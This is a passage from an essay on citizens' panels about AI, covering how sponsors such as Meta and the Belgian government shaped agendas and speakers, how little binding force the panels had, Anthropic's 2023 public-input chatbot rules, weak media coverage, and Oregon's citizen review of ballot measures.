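Companies that sponsor these panels have an interest in the outcome. Meta picked the four countries for its 2023 forum, and the discussions covered 12 questions about chatbots, such as whether they should use emotional cues or remember past conversations. None was about whether companies should build more powerful systems, or who should be able to stop them. A participant who wanted all AI development to slow down, as most Americans do, could not vote for a proposal to do that.

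Organisers reply that they have safeguards against bias. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials for the 2023 forum, and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted those for 2025. Stanford publishes the results whether or not the companies like them. These safeguards protect well against slanted answers but not against a narrow agenda, because a fair discussion of how a chatbot should behave still leaves out the risks that companies and their critics disagree about.

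Government sponsors can steer a panel too. Petit and Oleart observed the Belgian sessions and call the result "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used citizens to make existing policy look democratic. By their account, the organisers gave members no briefing at the start, but did hand out a list of books and films that included works by two Microsoft executives and the science fiction series *Black Mirror*. None of the more than 40 experts who took part came from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a member pointed out that speakers on military AI kept mentioning Ukraine but never Israel, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.

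Their most serious charge is that, after members had been critical of AI early on, the organisers changed the choice of speakers for the final weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. If so, some of the rise in trust in AI may reflect whom members heard at the end. It could also reflect a fair correction of a one-sided start. Nobody can tell, because there was no second group that heard the original speakers.

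Petit and Oleart go too far when they say that the panel ended up reproducing the interests of big technology companies. Like the industry, the members wanted Europe to invest in AI. But they also floated a tax on robots and payment for artists whose work AI draws on, and one of the nine messages in their report dealt with AI's environmental footprint.

### Does anyone have to act on the results?

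None of the panels in the table had binding force. The Belgian panel also started late, more than two months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The organisers asked members for a broad vision of AI's future rather than specific recommendations, partly because technical advice might soon go out of date. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that they presented the results to political decision-makers and companies in May 2024. An announcement from Press Club Brussels acknowledged that EU policy did not sufficiently reflect members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment. Decision-makers can easily welcome a vision that contains no specific proposals, and it is hard to show that they have failed to carry it out.

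Companies have a similar record. Meta says that it uses its forums to inform decisions and will publish updates on their effects. The only example in its overview, a tool that detects abusive speech in its virtual worlds, came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* sets out what participants wanted from agents but names no product that has changed as a result. Changes may take time, and the companies may have made some without announcing them, but participants have no way to check.

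The clearest case of a company acting on public input comes from 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants were not a panel chosen by lot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. However, Anthropic chose which principle to keep.

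Some defenders of panels don't want them to have binding force, since members answer to nobody and may get things wrong. A sponsor can still commit to replying publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date and explaining any rejections. The 1976 moratorium on DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further, because it gave Harvard's scientists a strong interest in seeing the citizen review board finish its work. A city setting up a panel on data centres could do the same with a moratorium on construction. No legislature has offered to delay the release of an AI model until a panel reports.

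### Would anyone hear about it?

The Belgian members wrote that they were surprised by "the limited interest of the Belgian media" in their work. Reporters tend to look for conflict, and there was very little among 60 strangers who approved nine messages almost unanimously. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects, since a panel is partly meant to start a wider debate. If only the sponsor reads the report, the panel becomes another form of the insider strategy, although the people involved are better chosen.

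One answer is to make panels permanent, so that politicians and journalists learn to expect them. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends that Scotland set up a standing, properly funded assembly on AI. It cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. But a standing assembly would give most of that 60% no more input than they have now, unless it also took evidence from people who weren't selected as members.

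Oregon has sent the findings of citizens' panels directly to voters, without depending on journalists. At several elections since 2010, a panel of about two dozen voters, chosen to reflect the state, has spent several days examining a ballot measure and then written a page on the main facts and the best arguments on each side. The state printed this page in the pamphlet it posts to every household with a registered voter. The method would have suited the 41 measures on data centres in November 2026 well, because voters already cared about the subject and had a decision to make. Panels could have told them which complaints about water and electricity bills were true.
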